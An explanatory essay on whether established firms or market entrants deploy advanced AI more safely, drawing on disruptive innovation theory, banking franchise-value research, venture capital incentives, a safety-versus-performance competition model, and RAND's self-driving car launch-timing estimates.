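# Does it matter for safety whether incumbents or newcomers deploy advanced AI?

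## What counts as an incumbent, a newcomer and a deployment

Advanced AI reaches the public mostly through two kinds of company. Incumbents already have customers and add AI to what they sell them, like a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. Newcomers use AI to enter a market and win customers from the firms already there, as robotaxi companies do with taxis. There are reasons to expect the two to differ in how carefully they work. An incumbent usually has more to lose from an accident and more experience with its regulators, while a newcomer may understand the technology better and have no older business to protect. Whether they differ in the harm they actually cause is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer partly because several of the best-known companies are both incumbents and newcomers.

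### Position in the market, not age or wealth

A firm deploys AI when it uses it on customers, patients or the public. An incumbent is a firm already established in the market where it deploys the AI. A newcomer is a firm that enters that market with AI, however old or rich it is elsewhere. For example, a forty-year-old software company that starts to underwrite mortgages with a model is a newcomer to lending, while an established town bank with twelve employees is an incumbent.

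The line is drawn this way because most of what might make an established firm safer is specific to one market, such as a licence it could lose, a working relationship with one regulator, or long experience of how its customers get hurt. Money is the exception, since a parent company can move it between markets, so a firm's wealth is better recorded separately than included in the definition. Newcomers also stop being new at some point, but no natural date marks the change, so anyone who counts accidents by type of firm has to choose one.

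### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

People who write about newcomers often use the word "disruptive", usually in a loose sense. The theory behind it comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who studied makers of computer disk drives. When a new kind of drive did better on what customers already valued, such as capacity, the established makers tended to lead and to keep their position. When it did no better on capacity but was smaller, lighter or more rugged, new firms led and the established ones languished or failed. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) trace the whole theory to that pattern in *Disruptive Innovation*. They define a sustaining innovation as a new technology that improves what established firms already sell to their existing customers. A disruptive innovation is one that lets entrants start in neglected or new segments and later displace the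 established firms.

*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains how the displacement happens. Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, usually the most profitable ones, and end up offering everyone else more than they need. An entrant then sells something simpler and often cheaper, either to those over-served customers (a "low-end foothold") or to people who had been buying nothing (a "new-market foothold"). The established firms don't fight for this business because they see thin margins in it. The entrant improves its product and moves upmarket, and disruption has occurred once mainstream customers switch in volume. Steel is a standard example. In the 1960s, small mills began making low-quality reinforcing bar in electric furnaces, a product the big steelmakers were happy to give up (Ojomo, 2025, *Why AI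 is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*). By the 1990s and 2000s, the small mills were making sheet steel.

Horn (2024), in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?*, gives an AI example of each kind. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were largely using AI to improve what they already offered, which makes it a sustaining innovation for them. ChatGPT, the chatbot made by OpenAI, might prove disruptive to tutoring and to Chegg, a company that sells study help. Horn's test for the label has four parts:

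- The new business starts with people who buy nothing at present, or who get more than they need.
- Its product is worse by the old measures of performance.
- Its product is simpler, handier or cheaper, and can improve without taking on the incumbents' costs.
- It does not alarm the incumbents, who see no profit in following it.

Private tutoring fits the strict sense of disruption fairly well. Pupils whose parents could never afford a tutor can ask a chatbot, which at first did the job worse than a tutor would. Chegg is a harder case, because its paying subscribers were probably among the first students to try a chatbot, and a firm quickly becomes alarmed when it is losing its core customers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the term in a looser sense, listing Chegg, Grammarly and Stack Overflow among "AI-disrupted firms" because AI now does much of what they sell.

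The narrow sense of disruption is worth keeping because it distinguishes being disruptive from being a newcomer. Uber was a newcomer to the taxi business, but Christensen and colleagues deny that it disrupted taxis. Their reasons are that it launched in San Francisco, where taxis already served people well, that most of its customers already hired rides, and that few of them thought its service inferior. They say much the same of Tesla, which began with buyers willing to spend $70,000 or more on a car. By this reasoning, a robotaxi company that sells rides in a city full of taxis is a newcomer with a sustaining innovation. An incumbent can also disrupt, usually by setting up a separate unit that is free to pursue small markets. Whether a technology is disruptive depends partly on how a business makes money. The internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, who could use it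 to make money the way they already did, but a disruptive one for shops that could not.

Researchers disagree about how well the theory describes what happens in business. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh asked one or more experts about each of 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had offered as examples. They looked for four elements: incumbents were steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, were able to respond to the threat, and floundered anyway. Only seven cases had all four. In 60 of them the experts did not think that incumbents had gone beyond customers' needs, and in 29 the incumbents did not flounder. Experts could be wrong about individual cases, but a few mistakes would not explain why only seven of the 77 fit. In the theory's favour, Christensen and colleagues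 report that four of their six industry forecasts came out as predicted, and that in a small experiment business students got better at picking successful ventures after a lesson in the theory. This evidence is enough to justify using the theory's vocabulary to describe how a firm enters a market, but not to justify assuming that newcomers win.

One physician in the survey, asked whether ordinary surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" A disruptive product starts out worse by the accepted measures, and in medicine or transport one of those measures is how often people get hurt. Customers may accept a worse essay tutor because it is cheap, but few will knowingly accept a worse surgeon, and regulators often forbid it. So the low-end route is probably open to few newcomers in dangerous markets, and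 most have to start with a product at least as good as the incumbents'. The exception is when customers would otherwise go without. A mediocre service may still be an improvement for a patient who cannot reach a doctor, and comparing it with the incumbent's record would be misleading.

### Who builds the model and who uses it

A developer is the firm that trains an AI model, and a deployer is the firm that uses it on customers, patients or the public. One firm may be both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also separates developers of general-purpose models from developers of specialised systems for one application or industry.

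Legislators have begun to give developers and deployers different duties. From 1 January 2027 the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as loans, jobs, housing and health care. A developer will have to tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data it was trained on, and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. A deployer will have to tell consumers that it uses the system, explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. In discrimination cases courts will divide liability according to relative fault, and a developer will be liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. A lender that builds a scoring system and keeps it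 in-house counts only as a deployer, but a firm that deliberately reworks a general tool into a scoring system becomes a developer.

The EU's AI Act draws this boundary differently. Under its definitions, which are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, whether its own or another firm's. A start-up that builds a medical app around another firm's model is therefore a provider under the Act. For comparing safety records, it is more useful to treat the start-up as the deployer, since it chooses which patients get the app and what happens when the app is wrong.

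A deployer of either type can use a model from a developer of either type. A start-up can sell an email assistant that runs on Google's Gemini and is meant to replace products such as Google's own Gmail. Microsoft, an incumbent in office software, put OpenAI's models into Word and Excel. An accident in either product might come from the model, from the way the deployer used it, or from both, and a count of accidents by type of deployer would not show which. Ownership complicates this further, as four cases show.

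| Case | Position where the AI is used | Tie to an established firm | Who develops, who deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Newcomer to transport | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns it | Waymo does both |
| Cruise | Newcomer to taxi service | General Motors, an incumbent in carmaking, bought it as a start-up | Cruise did both |
| Tesla | Newcomer to taxi service | It is itself an established carmaker | Tesla does both |
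| A bank that lends through a start-up's software | Incumbent in lending | The bank is the established firm | The start-up develops, the bank deploys |

All three robotaxi companies count as newcomers, though none had to manage on a start-up's resources throughout, and their safety records differ considerably. This suggests that the label is too coarse to explain much. It helps to break it into four traits that a firm can have to different degrees. A firm's safety practices are what it does to prevent harm, such as testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, and stopping when something goes wrong. Its liability exposure is how much it would itself have to pay if its product hurt someone, which depends on its assets as well as on the law. Its familiarity with regulators is its experience with the rules in its market and the officials who enforce them. Its risk appetite is how much chance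 of serious loss it accepts in return for possible gain.

The traits that distinguish incumbents from newcomers, such as liability exposure and familiarity with regulators, do not always occur together. Waymo had high liability exposure from the start because it had a rich parent, but it had no history in transport and had to build familiarity with regulators. A finding that newcomers have more accidents would not show which trait was responsible. A legislator would want to know, because compulsory insurance addresses low exposure but does little about inexperience.

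### What a fair comparison needs

Counts of accidents mislead because firms differ in size. A fair comparison divides harm by how much people use the product, measured in units such as miles driven, loans made or patients treated. Suppose that in one year robotaxi firm A injures 40 people over 20 million miles, and firm B injures 12 people over 3 million miles. A injures more than three times as many people as B, but its rate is 2 injuries per million miles, half of B's rate of 4.

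The rate can mislead too, if the firms do different work. Here are the same invented figures, split by where the cars drove.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 16 injuries in 16 million miles (1.0 per million) | 1 injury in 1 million miles (1.0 per million) |
| City centre | 24 injuries in 4 million miles (6.0 per million) | 11 injuries in 2 million miles (5.5 per million) |
| All driving | 40 injuries in 20 million miles (2.0 per million) | 12 injuries in 3 million miles (4.0 per million) |

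Firm B is level with A in the suburbs and slightly better in the city. Its overall rate is double A's only because it does two-thirds of its driving where driving is dangerous. (The small advantage in the city means nothing either. With 11 injuries, luck alone could easily have moved the count by three or four.)

The same problem arises wherever newcomers start with easy cases. Christensen and colleagues describe walk-in clinics that follow standard protocols to treat a small but growing number of disorders, while general practitioners see everybody else. A clinic that treats mainly sore throats will harm few patients even if it is careless. Ojomo expects AI tools to follow a similar course, moving from minor assistive tasks into the core work of organisations. If they do, a good record in the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones. A fair comparison of incumbents and newcomers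 therefore requires similar stakes as well as similar products.

Reporting duties also have to match. If one firm must report every scraped bumper and another only the crashes that put someone in hospital, the firm that reports more will look more dangerous. Such mismatches are common because rules often depend on the type of organisation rather than the software. Colorado's new act exempts most organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, including hospitals, from most of its disclosure duties. A new health app that the federal law doesn't cover gets no such exemption, even if it uses the same model to make the same kind of decision.

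That leaves selection effects, which are differences caused by which firms, products or customers are in each group rather than by the trait under study. One source is that failed firms drop out of the comparison. In Christensen's disk-drive study, only 6% of the entrants that took on incumbents with a sustaining innovation succeeded. If entry by AI firms is anything like that, a study of the companies in business today compares incumbents with the few newcomers that survived. Those survivors could be safer than newcomers as a whole, because careless firms may have failed after an accident, or less safe, because careful firms may have run out of money while they were still testing. Researchers can check for selection effects by keeping failed firms in the data, by comparing firms that serve similar customers, and by following the same firm as it ages. If a newcomer's accident rate falls with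 its years in the market, experience is a plausible cause, provided that the firm has not moved to easier work.

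## The case that established firms deploy AI more safely

The case for incumbents rests mainly on incentives. A bank or hospital group that has spent decades building a business could lose much of it if a new AI system hurt people, so it has reason to go slowly, and it already employs people whose job is to hold back risky projects. A newcomer usually has less to lose, is often short of money, and may answer to investors who prefer big risks to small ones. These incentives might lead the same sensible manager to delay a launch at an incumbent but go ahead at a newcomer.

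### What an incumbent has to lose

Franchise value is the future profit a firm would lose if an accident led to the loss of its licence, customers or reputation. Suppose two firms have built the same AI tool for reading scans, with the same danger to each patient, and each could spend another three months testing it. The delay would cost either firm $5 million in sales and cut the chance of an accident bad enough to close the business from 2% to 1%. An incumbent that expects $2 billion of future profits would do the testing, because the lower risk is worth $20 million to it. A newcomer that expects $100 million would launch without the extra testing, because the same reduction in risk is worth only $1 million to it.

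The best-known evidence for this effect comes from banks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks did not run into serious trouble until the early 1980s. The federal government had by then insured deposits for about fifty years, at a premium that did not rise with a bank's risk. Owners could therefore take risks with insured deposits, keep the gains and leave the insurer with the losses. Keeley hypothesized that owners had held back to avoid losing their bank charters, which were valuable partly because the law limited competition. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

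Keeley measured a bank's charter value by adding the market value of its shares to the book value of its debts, then dividing by the book value of its assets. If the shares and debts come to $520 million and the assets to $500 million, the ratio is 1.04, and the extra 4% is roughly the value of the bank's position in its market. Keeley used two measures of risk. One was the interest rate a bank paid on large certificates of deposit, whose holders had reason to demand higher rates from a riskier bank. The other was the bank's capital as a share of its assets, at market values. In a working paper with the same title, Keeley (1988) used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk rose as charter values fell, which supported the hypothesis.

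Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They measured risk by how much a company's weekly stock returns varied. A company with franchise value equal to 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar one with none. The link also held within the same companies over time, so fixed differences between cautious and reckless firms cannot explain all of it. Banks with high franchise value made about as many risky loans as the others, but they held more capital and spread their lending more widely. If AI deployers behave the same way, incumbents may be as willing as newcomers to use a risky model but will put stronger safeguards around it.

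Later research has often contradicted the hypothesis. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, studied US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò and Zotova, in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, also reject the hypothesis for listed banks in the US, Europe and Asia from 1985 to 2017. The way franchise value is measured may partly explain these results. A bank's shares can be valuable because investors expect the government to rescue it, and owners who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. De Nicolò finds that gains from government guarantees do go with higher measured franchise value. *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (2014) offers another explanation, that a valuable bank can borrow more and so take risks on a larger scale. Hartmann and Carletti (2002),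 in *Competition and Stability*, had already concluded from a survey of the literature that the supposed trade-off between competition and stability does not generally hold. The idea still has supporters, and the European Central Bank wrote in 2025 that a valuable deposit business may make a bank less inclined to take risks. It seems best to treat franchise value as one influence on a firm's caution, which others can outweigh.

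With AI, too, a trusted incumbent can put a flawed tool in front of far more people than a newcomer can, so it may do more harm in total even if it does less harm per use. The analogy with banks is weaker in another respect, because an insolvent bank can lose its whole franchise, while a software company whose assistant gives dangerous medical advice may lose only some of that product's customers. Franchise value should therefore restrain firms most where a single accident could end the business.

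### Staff, records and insurers

Incumbents also have safety arrangements that predate AI. A bank has compliance officers who know which lending decisions its regulators are likely to question. A hospital has years of records of falls, wrong doses and missed diagnoses, so its staff can notice if missed diagnoses become more common after it installs an AI tool. A newcomer has no earlier record and must find a comparison elsewhere. Insurers can provide an outside check. An insurer that has covered a trucking company for twenty years knows its claims history and can charge more, or refuse cover, until the company has tested a new system.

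These are reasons to expect a difference, but they aren't evidence of one. Compliance staff can spend their days on paperwork that does little for safety, and records of human mistakes may be a poor guide to the mistakes a model makes. A tired nurse might misread one chart, but a model that can't read a certain kind of chart will misread it on every ward. The incumbent's advantage is probably largest when AI takes over a familiar task, such as scoring loan applications, and smallest when the firm uses AI for a task it has never done.

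### Why a newcomer may accept more risk

The first reason is limited liability. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they put into a company. If a firm with $10 million of assets and no insurance does $100 million of damage, others bear at least $90 million of the cost. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The shareholders of a large company have the same legal protection, but the company can usually pay for the damage.

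A start-up also has limited cash, because investors tend to provide money in stages and want to see progress before they pay for the next one. A start-up that has ten months of cash and spends six months on extra testing may not survive to benefit from what it learns, while an incumbent that delays for six months mostly loses some sales. A start-up's owners may be more tempted to cut corners as the cash runs down, because they have less left to lose.

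Venture capitalists buy shares in many start-ups with other people's money, and depend on very few of them for most of their profit. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, cite data from one large investor in venture funds, in which about 6% of the investments generated about 60% of the returns. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty start-ups, loses everything on nineteen and gets back sixty times its stake in the last, it triples its money. The fund's managers typically receive 20% of its profits but do not share its losses, so they have a further reason to favour risk. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists use their influence to push founders towards high-risk strategies, including growing at a heavy loss and defying regulators.

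An example adapted from Broughman and Wansley shows how such an investor can want something the public would refuse. A start-up chooses between a careful plan and a gamble, each with an even chance of going well or badly. The firm's value in each outcome comes from their example, but the harm is invented. If the gamble goes badly, the product injures people and the firm has nothing left to compensate them with.

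| | Careful plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's value if things go badly | $16 million | $0 |
| Firm's value if things go well | $50 million | $100 million |
| Average value to the owners | $33 million | $50 million |
| Unpaid harm if things go badly | $0 | $60 million |
| Average value after subtracting harm | $33 million | $20 million |

The investor prefers the gamble because its expected value is $50 million, compared with $33 million for the careful plan. An investor with twenty such firms, with independent outcomes, would lose all twenty gambles only about once in a million times, so the risk of getting nothing from any one firm hardly matters to it. Counting the harm makes the careful plan better, as it would whenever the harm in the bad case exceeds $34 million. The table leaves out whatever customers gain from a successful product beyond the price they pay, which could be large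 enough to justify the gamble. But the investor has no reason to count that gain either, so its choice would match the public's only by luck.

Founders are often more cautious than their investors because much of their wealth is in one company. Broughman and Wansley explain how the form of the investment can make a founder less cautious. In their example, a founder chooses between two plans, each with four equally likely outcomes. The careful plan produces a firm worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million. The gamble produces a firm worth nothing in two cases and $50 million or $150 million in the others. A founder who owned the whole firm might well choose the careful plan, because it always leaves something. But the investors hold preferred shares, which entitle them to take back their $20 million before the founder gets anything. The careful plan then leaves the founder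 nothing in two of the four cases, as the gamble does, and there is much less to share in the other two. Investors can make the gamble more attractive by letting the founder sell some shares early or by promising a soft landing if the company fails.

Broughman and Wansley write about financial risk and do not measure accidents. Their argument also covers only some newcomers, since fewer than one in 400 new American businesses raises venture capital, and a firm with a rich parent company, such as Waymo, is under less pressure to grow before its cash runs out. Incumbents' shareholders are not very different from venture capitalists. Many also hold shares in lots of companies, and companies commonly use stock options to encourage cautious chief executives to take more risk. A listed incumbent's franchise value and its managers' desire to keep their jobs probably limit the risks it takes.

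### When safety costs performance

If newcomers can get away with less safety, they may win customers more easily. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study this in *Safety vs. Performance*, using a simplified market in which an incumbent and a newcomer each train a model. Each model should be both useful and safe, but these aims partly conflict, as when a user asks for dangerous information.

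For an input x, the most useful output is ⟨β₁, x⟩ and the safest is ⟨β₂, x⟩. Here β₁ and β₂ are lists of weights, and the brackets mean that one multiplies each feature of the input by its weight and adds up the results. A company's own model has weights β. Two loss functions give its average squared distance from each ideal:

- Performance loss: L₁(β) = E[(⟨β₁, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²]
- Safety loss: L₂(β) = E[(⟨β₂, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²]

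Each company starts with a set of unlabelled examples. It labels a share α of them with the most useful output and the rest with the safest one, then trains on the mixture, so a higher α makes the model more useful and less safe. A company's reputation suffers if its safety loss exceeds a limit, τ. Each company therefore minimises its performance loss within its limit, which is stricter for the incumbent than for the newcomer (τᵢ < τₑ). All users choose the model that performs better. The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples the newcomer needs to match or beat the incumbent's performance.

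A newcomer can enter the market even when the incumbent has unlimited data. Suppose the newcomer has no safety limit, while the incumbent learns an exact compromise between the two ideals, αβ₁ + (1 − α)β₂. If L* is the average squared gap between the most useful and the safest outputs, the incumbent's safety loss is α²L* and its performance loss is (1 − α)²L*. Let L* be 1 and the incumbent's limit 0.64. Then α can be no higher than 0.8, which leaves the incumbent with a performance loss of at least 0.04, however much data it has. The newcomer sets α to 1, so its performance loss comes only from limited data and shrinks towards zero as it collects more. With enough examples, its loss falls below 0.04 and it can enter. Loosening the incumbent's limit would make entry harder. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a language model's loss falls in proportion to the number of examples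 raised to the power −0.34. At that rate, moving the incumbent's limit from 0.64 to 0.81 would raise the newcomer's data requirement about sixtyfold.

When the incumbent's data is also finite, the threshold grows in proportion to the size of its dataset raised to a power, c. That exponent falls in steps as the dataset gets larger:

- **c = 1.** The incumbent has little data, and the shortage hurts it more than the safety limit does. If it doubles its data, the newcomer must double its own.
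- **c = 0.75.** The incumbent now has to train more conservatively to avoid overfitting to the safety labels, so it gains less from extra data. If it doubles its data, the newcomer needs only about 68% more.
- **c = 0.** The incumbent is close to the best performance its safety limit allows, and further data does almost nothing to keep the newcomer out.

A newcomer with its own safety limit can still enter with finite data, as long as its limit is looser than the incumbent's. But the data needed rises steeply as the two limits converge. Halving the difference between the lowest performance losses the two firms could reach multiplies the data needed by nearly eight at first, and by fifteen or more once the difference is small.

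Jagadeesan and colleagues assume, rather than find, that the incumbent has the stricter limit. Their reasons are that some regulation places stricter requirements on companies that use a great deal of computing power in training, and that a company with many users is more likely to have its failures discovered. These reasons are sensible, but they concern a company's size more than whether it is established. A newcomer that trained an enormous model, or gained a hundred million users within months, would presumably face the same scrutiny. If the limits were equal, the newcomer could no longer catch up with an incumbent that had unlimited data.

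In the model, a newcomer can win users by being less safe if the public and regulators demand less of it. Those weaker demands are an assumption, so the model is not evidence that newcomers are less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result "a race to the bottom for safety", and regulators who watch only the dominant firms may get more competition at the expense of safety. The result also depends on a conflict between safety and performance, but avoiding crashes is a large part of a robotaxi's performance. If one AI model could fully satisfy both aims, an incumbent with unlimited data would keep its users however strict its safety limit was.

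### An incumbent that is losing its market

The main objection to the case for incumbents is that an established firm may not have much left to lose. The banks in Keeley's study were incumbents, and Keeley argues that competition made them riskier.

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialised in home loans, are an extreme case. As Demsetz and colleagues recount, higher interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s sharply reduced the value of the mortgages that thrifts held, and with it their capital. Meanwhile, a growing market in mortgage securities made new home loans less profitable. Owners with little capital and little franchise value had almost no reason to be careful, and many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Many thrifts failed, and taxpayers bailed out the insurance fund. The owners were in much the same position as those of a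 start-up with two months of cash left, because a risky bet might save the business and others would bear most of the loss if it failed.

An incumbent that is losing customers to AI companies could likewise decide that launching late is more dangerous to it than rushing. Google's change of release policy after ChatGPT appeared may be an example, and research on airline profits and accidents is also relevant. The pressure to rush probably depends on how the newcomer enters the market. A disruptive entrant may leave the incumbent's franchise value high for years, because it starts with customers the incumbent does not much want. A newcomer with a sustaining innovation, such as a robotaxi company, threatens that value from the start.

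Franchise value is therefore a much stronger reason to trust incumbents that expect to keep their markets than to trust those that don't. It also implies that even careful newcomers can make a market more dangerous, by giving incumbents less to protect. Comparing the two groups' accident rates after entry would miss this effect, because the incumbents' rate would already have risen. Researchers would need the incumbents' record from before the newcomers arrived.

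## The case that newcomers are as safe, and the case that the distinction misleads

There are several reasons to think that newcomers deploy AI at least as safely as incumbents. Long experience with an older technology can make it harder to notice what can go wrong with a new one, even for a firm that wants to avoid accidents. One accident can end a newcomer's whole business, while an incumbent's mistakes reach more people. Caution also leads to deaths when it delays a safer product. A more sceptical view is that neither kind of firm is safer as such, and that any difference comes from what the firms sell, the rules they work under, the competition they face and the people who run them.

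### Old routines and new hazards

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark ask why established firms often fail at seemingly minor changes to a product. They distinguish component knowledge, about a product's parts, from architectural knowledge, about how the parts work together. An architectural innovation keeps the basic technology of the parts but changes how they affect one another, so some of what an established firm knows becomes wrong. The firm is slow to notice because it has built that knowledge into its habits, such as which teams talk to each other and which information its engineers ignore.

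Their main evidence comes from aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. In the first kind, the contact aligner, the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or dirty the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. Both machines have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. Its precision hardly matters in a contact aligner, because the mask and wafer are touching during printing. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer, or the machine prints badly.

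Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it began to sell a machine that could also work in proximity mode. It treated the new mode as a routine extension and changed the gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed errors in wafer processing, which it believed had caused most problems with its contact aligners. Canon then brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and dismissed it as "merely a copy". Kasper left the industry in 1981. Canon made 67% of all sales of proximity aligners up to 1986, and Kasper made 8%.

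An incumbent that adds AI to a familiar service may blame the first warnings of a safety problem on causes it already knows. A newcomer that designs its service around AI is not in the habit of blaming those causes. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists read every scan independently so that each can catch what the other misses. It then has a model mark up each scan before either radiologist sees it. The radiologists and the scans are the same as before, but both radiologists may now overlook whatever the model overlooked. Managers who see more missed tumours may blame tiredness, because that was usually the cause in the past.

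Henderson and Clark studied commercial success, not accidents, and they note that other troubles, including rapid changes of top management, contributed to Kasper's decline. They also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the pattern they were looking for. The winning entrants, Canon and Nikon, were both camera makers with decades of experience in optics. Nikon later took the lead from another aligner company, GCA. The study therefore supports the claim that experience in a market can mislead a firm, but it doesn't show that inexperience is harmless. A newcomer still has to learn how patients or passengers get hurt, and much of what an incumbent knows about that will remain true after AI arrives.

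### What one accident costs, and how far an error spreads

The argument from franchise value can also favour newcomers. An incumbent has more to lose in total, but an accident with one of its many products may cost it only a small part of that. In the earlier example, extra testing was worth $20 million to the incumbent and $1 million to the newcomer, because the accident would have closed either firm. If the accident would instead cost the incumbent only 3% of its future profits, the testing is worth $600,000 to it, and the newcomer has the stronger reason to test.

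However, the threat of ruin deters a firm only up to a point. A firm that would close after a $100 million accident has no further financial reason to prevent a $1 billion one. It may also be tempted to hide what happened. As Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, General Motors wound down Cruise after a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman and Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators.

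Existing products give incumbents another motive for concealment. Merck kept its painkiller Vioxx on the market for about four years after a trial had raised concerns about heart attacks. AI can reveal old hazards like this one. If a hospital group's new model found tumours in scans that its radiologists had passed as clear, publishing the result would invite lawsuits, a risk that a newcomer with no past scans would not face.

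An incumbent's wider reach matters too. Google, for example, introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to American users in May 2024. By July 2025 they reached 2 billion people a month, according to Briefly's *How the 'confident authority' of Google AI Overviews*. The Guardian found that they had wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could make patients more likely to die. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* adds that Google played down its warnings that such advice might be wrong.

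At two billion users a month, an answer that endangered one user in a million would endanger 2,000 people every month, while a start-up with 50,000 users would probably never come across the problem. A newcomer can also reach hundreds of millions of people, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but OpenAI had to persuade people to try it, while Google showed its summaries to users who hadn't asked for them.

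Size also brings political influence. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), examines what happened after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Fossil-fuel companies gave more money to members of the US Congress. Members who received more of it tended to cast more votes against nuclear power than they had before, a link that appears only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, though they spoke no more than others about other public safety issues. An established industry seems to have used a safety scare to hold back a competitor. The study does not show that the industry also weakened the rules on its own products, but the same influence would presumably help with that too.

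### The cost of waiting

If a new product is safer than what people use now, holding it back for more testing also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the RAND research institute, estimated how many for self-driving cars in the United States. It compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions explored. At best it made little difference, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

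RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-launch scenario the cars learn from the miles they drive, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers.

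In a simplified calculation, self-driving cars save roughly D × s × r lives a year, where D is the number of road deaths there would be without them, s is the share of miles they drive, and r is how much safer they are than human drivers. If D is 40,000 and s and r are both 10%, as they might be soon after an early launch, the cars save 400 lives a year. Once they drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800 a year. An early launch therefore saves lives mainly by bringing that later stage forward.

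The case for launching at 10% thus depends heavily on whether early sales speed up learning and adoption. *The Enemy of Good* accepts that waiting might do little harm if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but calls this implausible. Waymo has since come close to achieving that kind of improvement. Slotkin reports that over 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. That distance is tiny compared with the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo's results may not carry over to roads outside the places where it operates, but they suggest that a company can get far beyond 10% with a small fleet. They also make further delay harder to defend, because the cars people would be waiting for are now much safer than human drivers.

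Kalra and Groves (2017) acknowledge in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve, and that users must supply those assumptions. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and stated that this had no influence on the work.

A regulator would struggle to apply the 10% threshold anyway. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99% confident that it was safer than a human driver. It also questions whether fewer deaths overall would be enough if, for example, more cyclists died. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that talk of lives saved by self-driving cars draws attention away from other ways to make roads safer. Slotkin,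 who favours the cars, gives the example of Helsinki, which lowered its speed limits over several decades and went a full year without a road death in 2024–25.

Delaying a safer product does harm, which is a reason to favour whichever firm has one first. This favours newcomers only where incumbents would have waited, and it does not favour a newcomer whose product is worse than what it replaces.

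### When an early accident sets a technology back

An early launch can also backfire. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves's warning that if the public is unprepared for the first deaths, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years". On the simplified figures above, reaching the later stage one year late would lose as many lives as the first cars would save in 72 years at their initial rate. Kalra thought the best time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

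Surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, suggest that a single death need not have such a lasting effect. In December 2017, 63% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The following March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber stopped its tests in four cities. In April the figure was 73%, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). It was down to 55% in 2022 but rose to 68% in 2023, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) puts it at about 60% in 2025. Meanwhile, Waymo has kept expanding.

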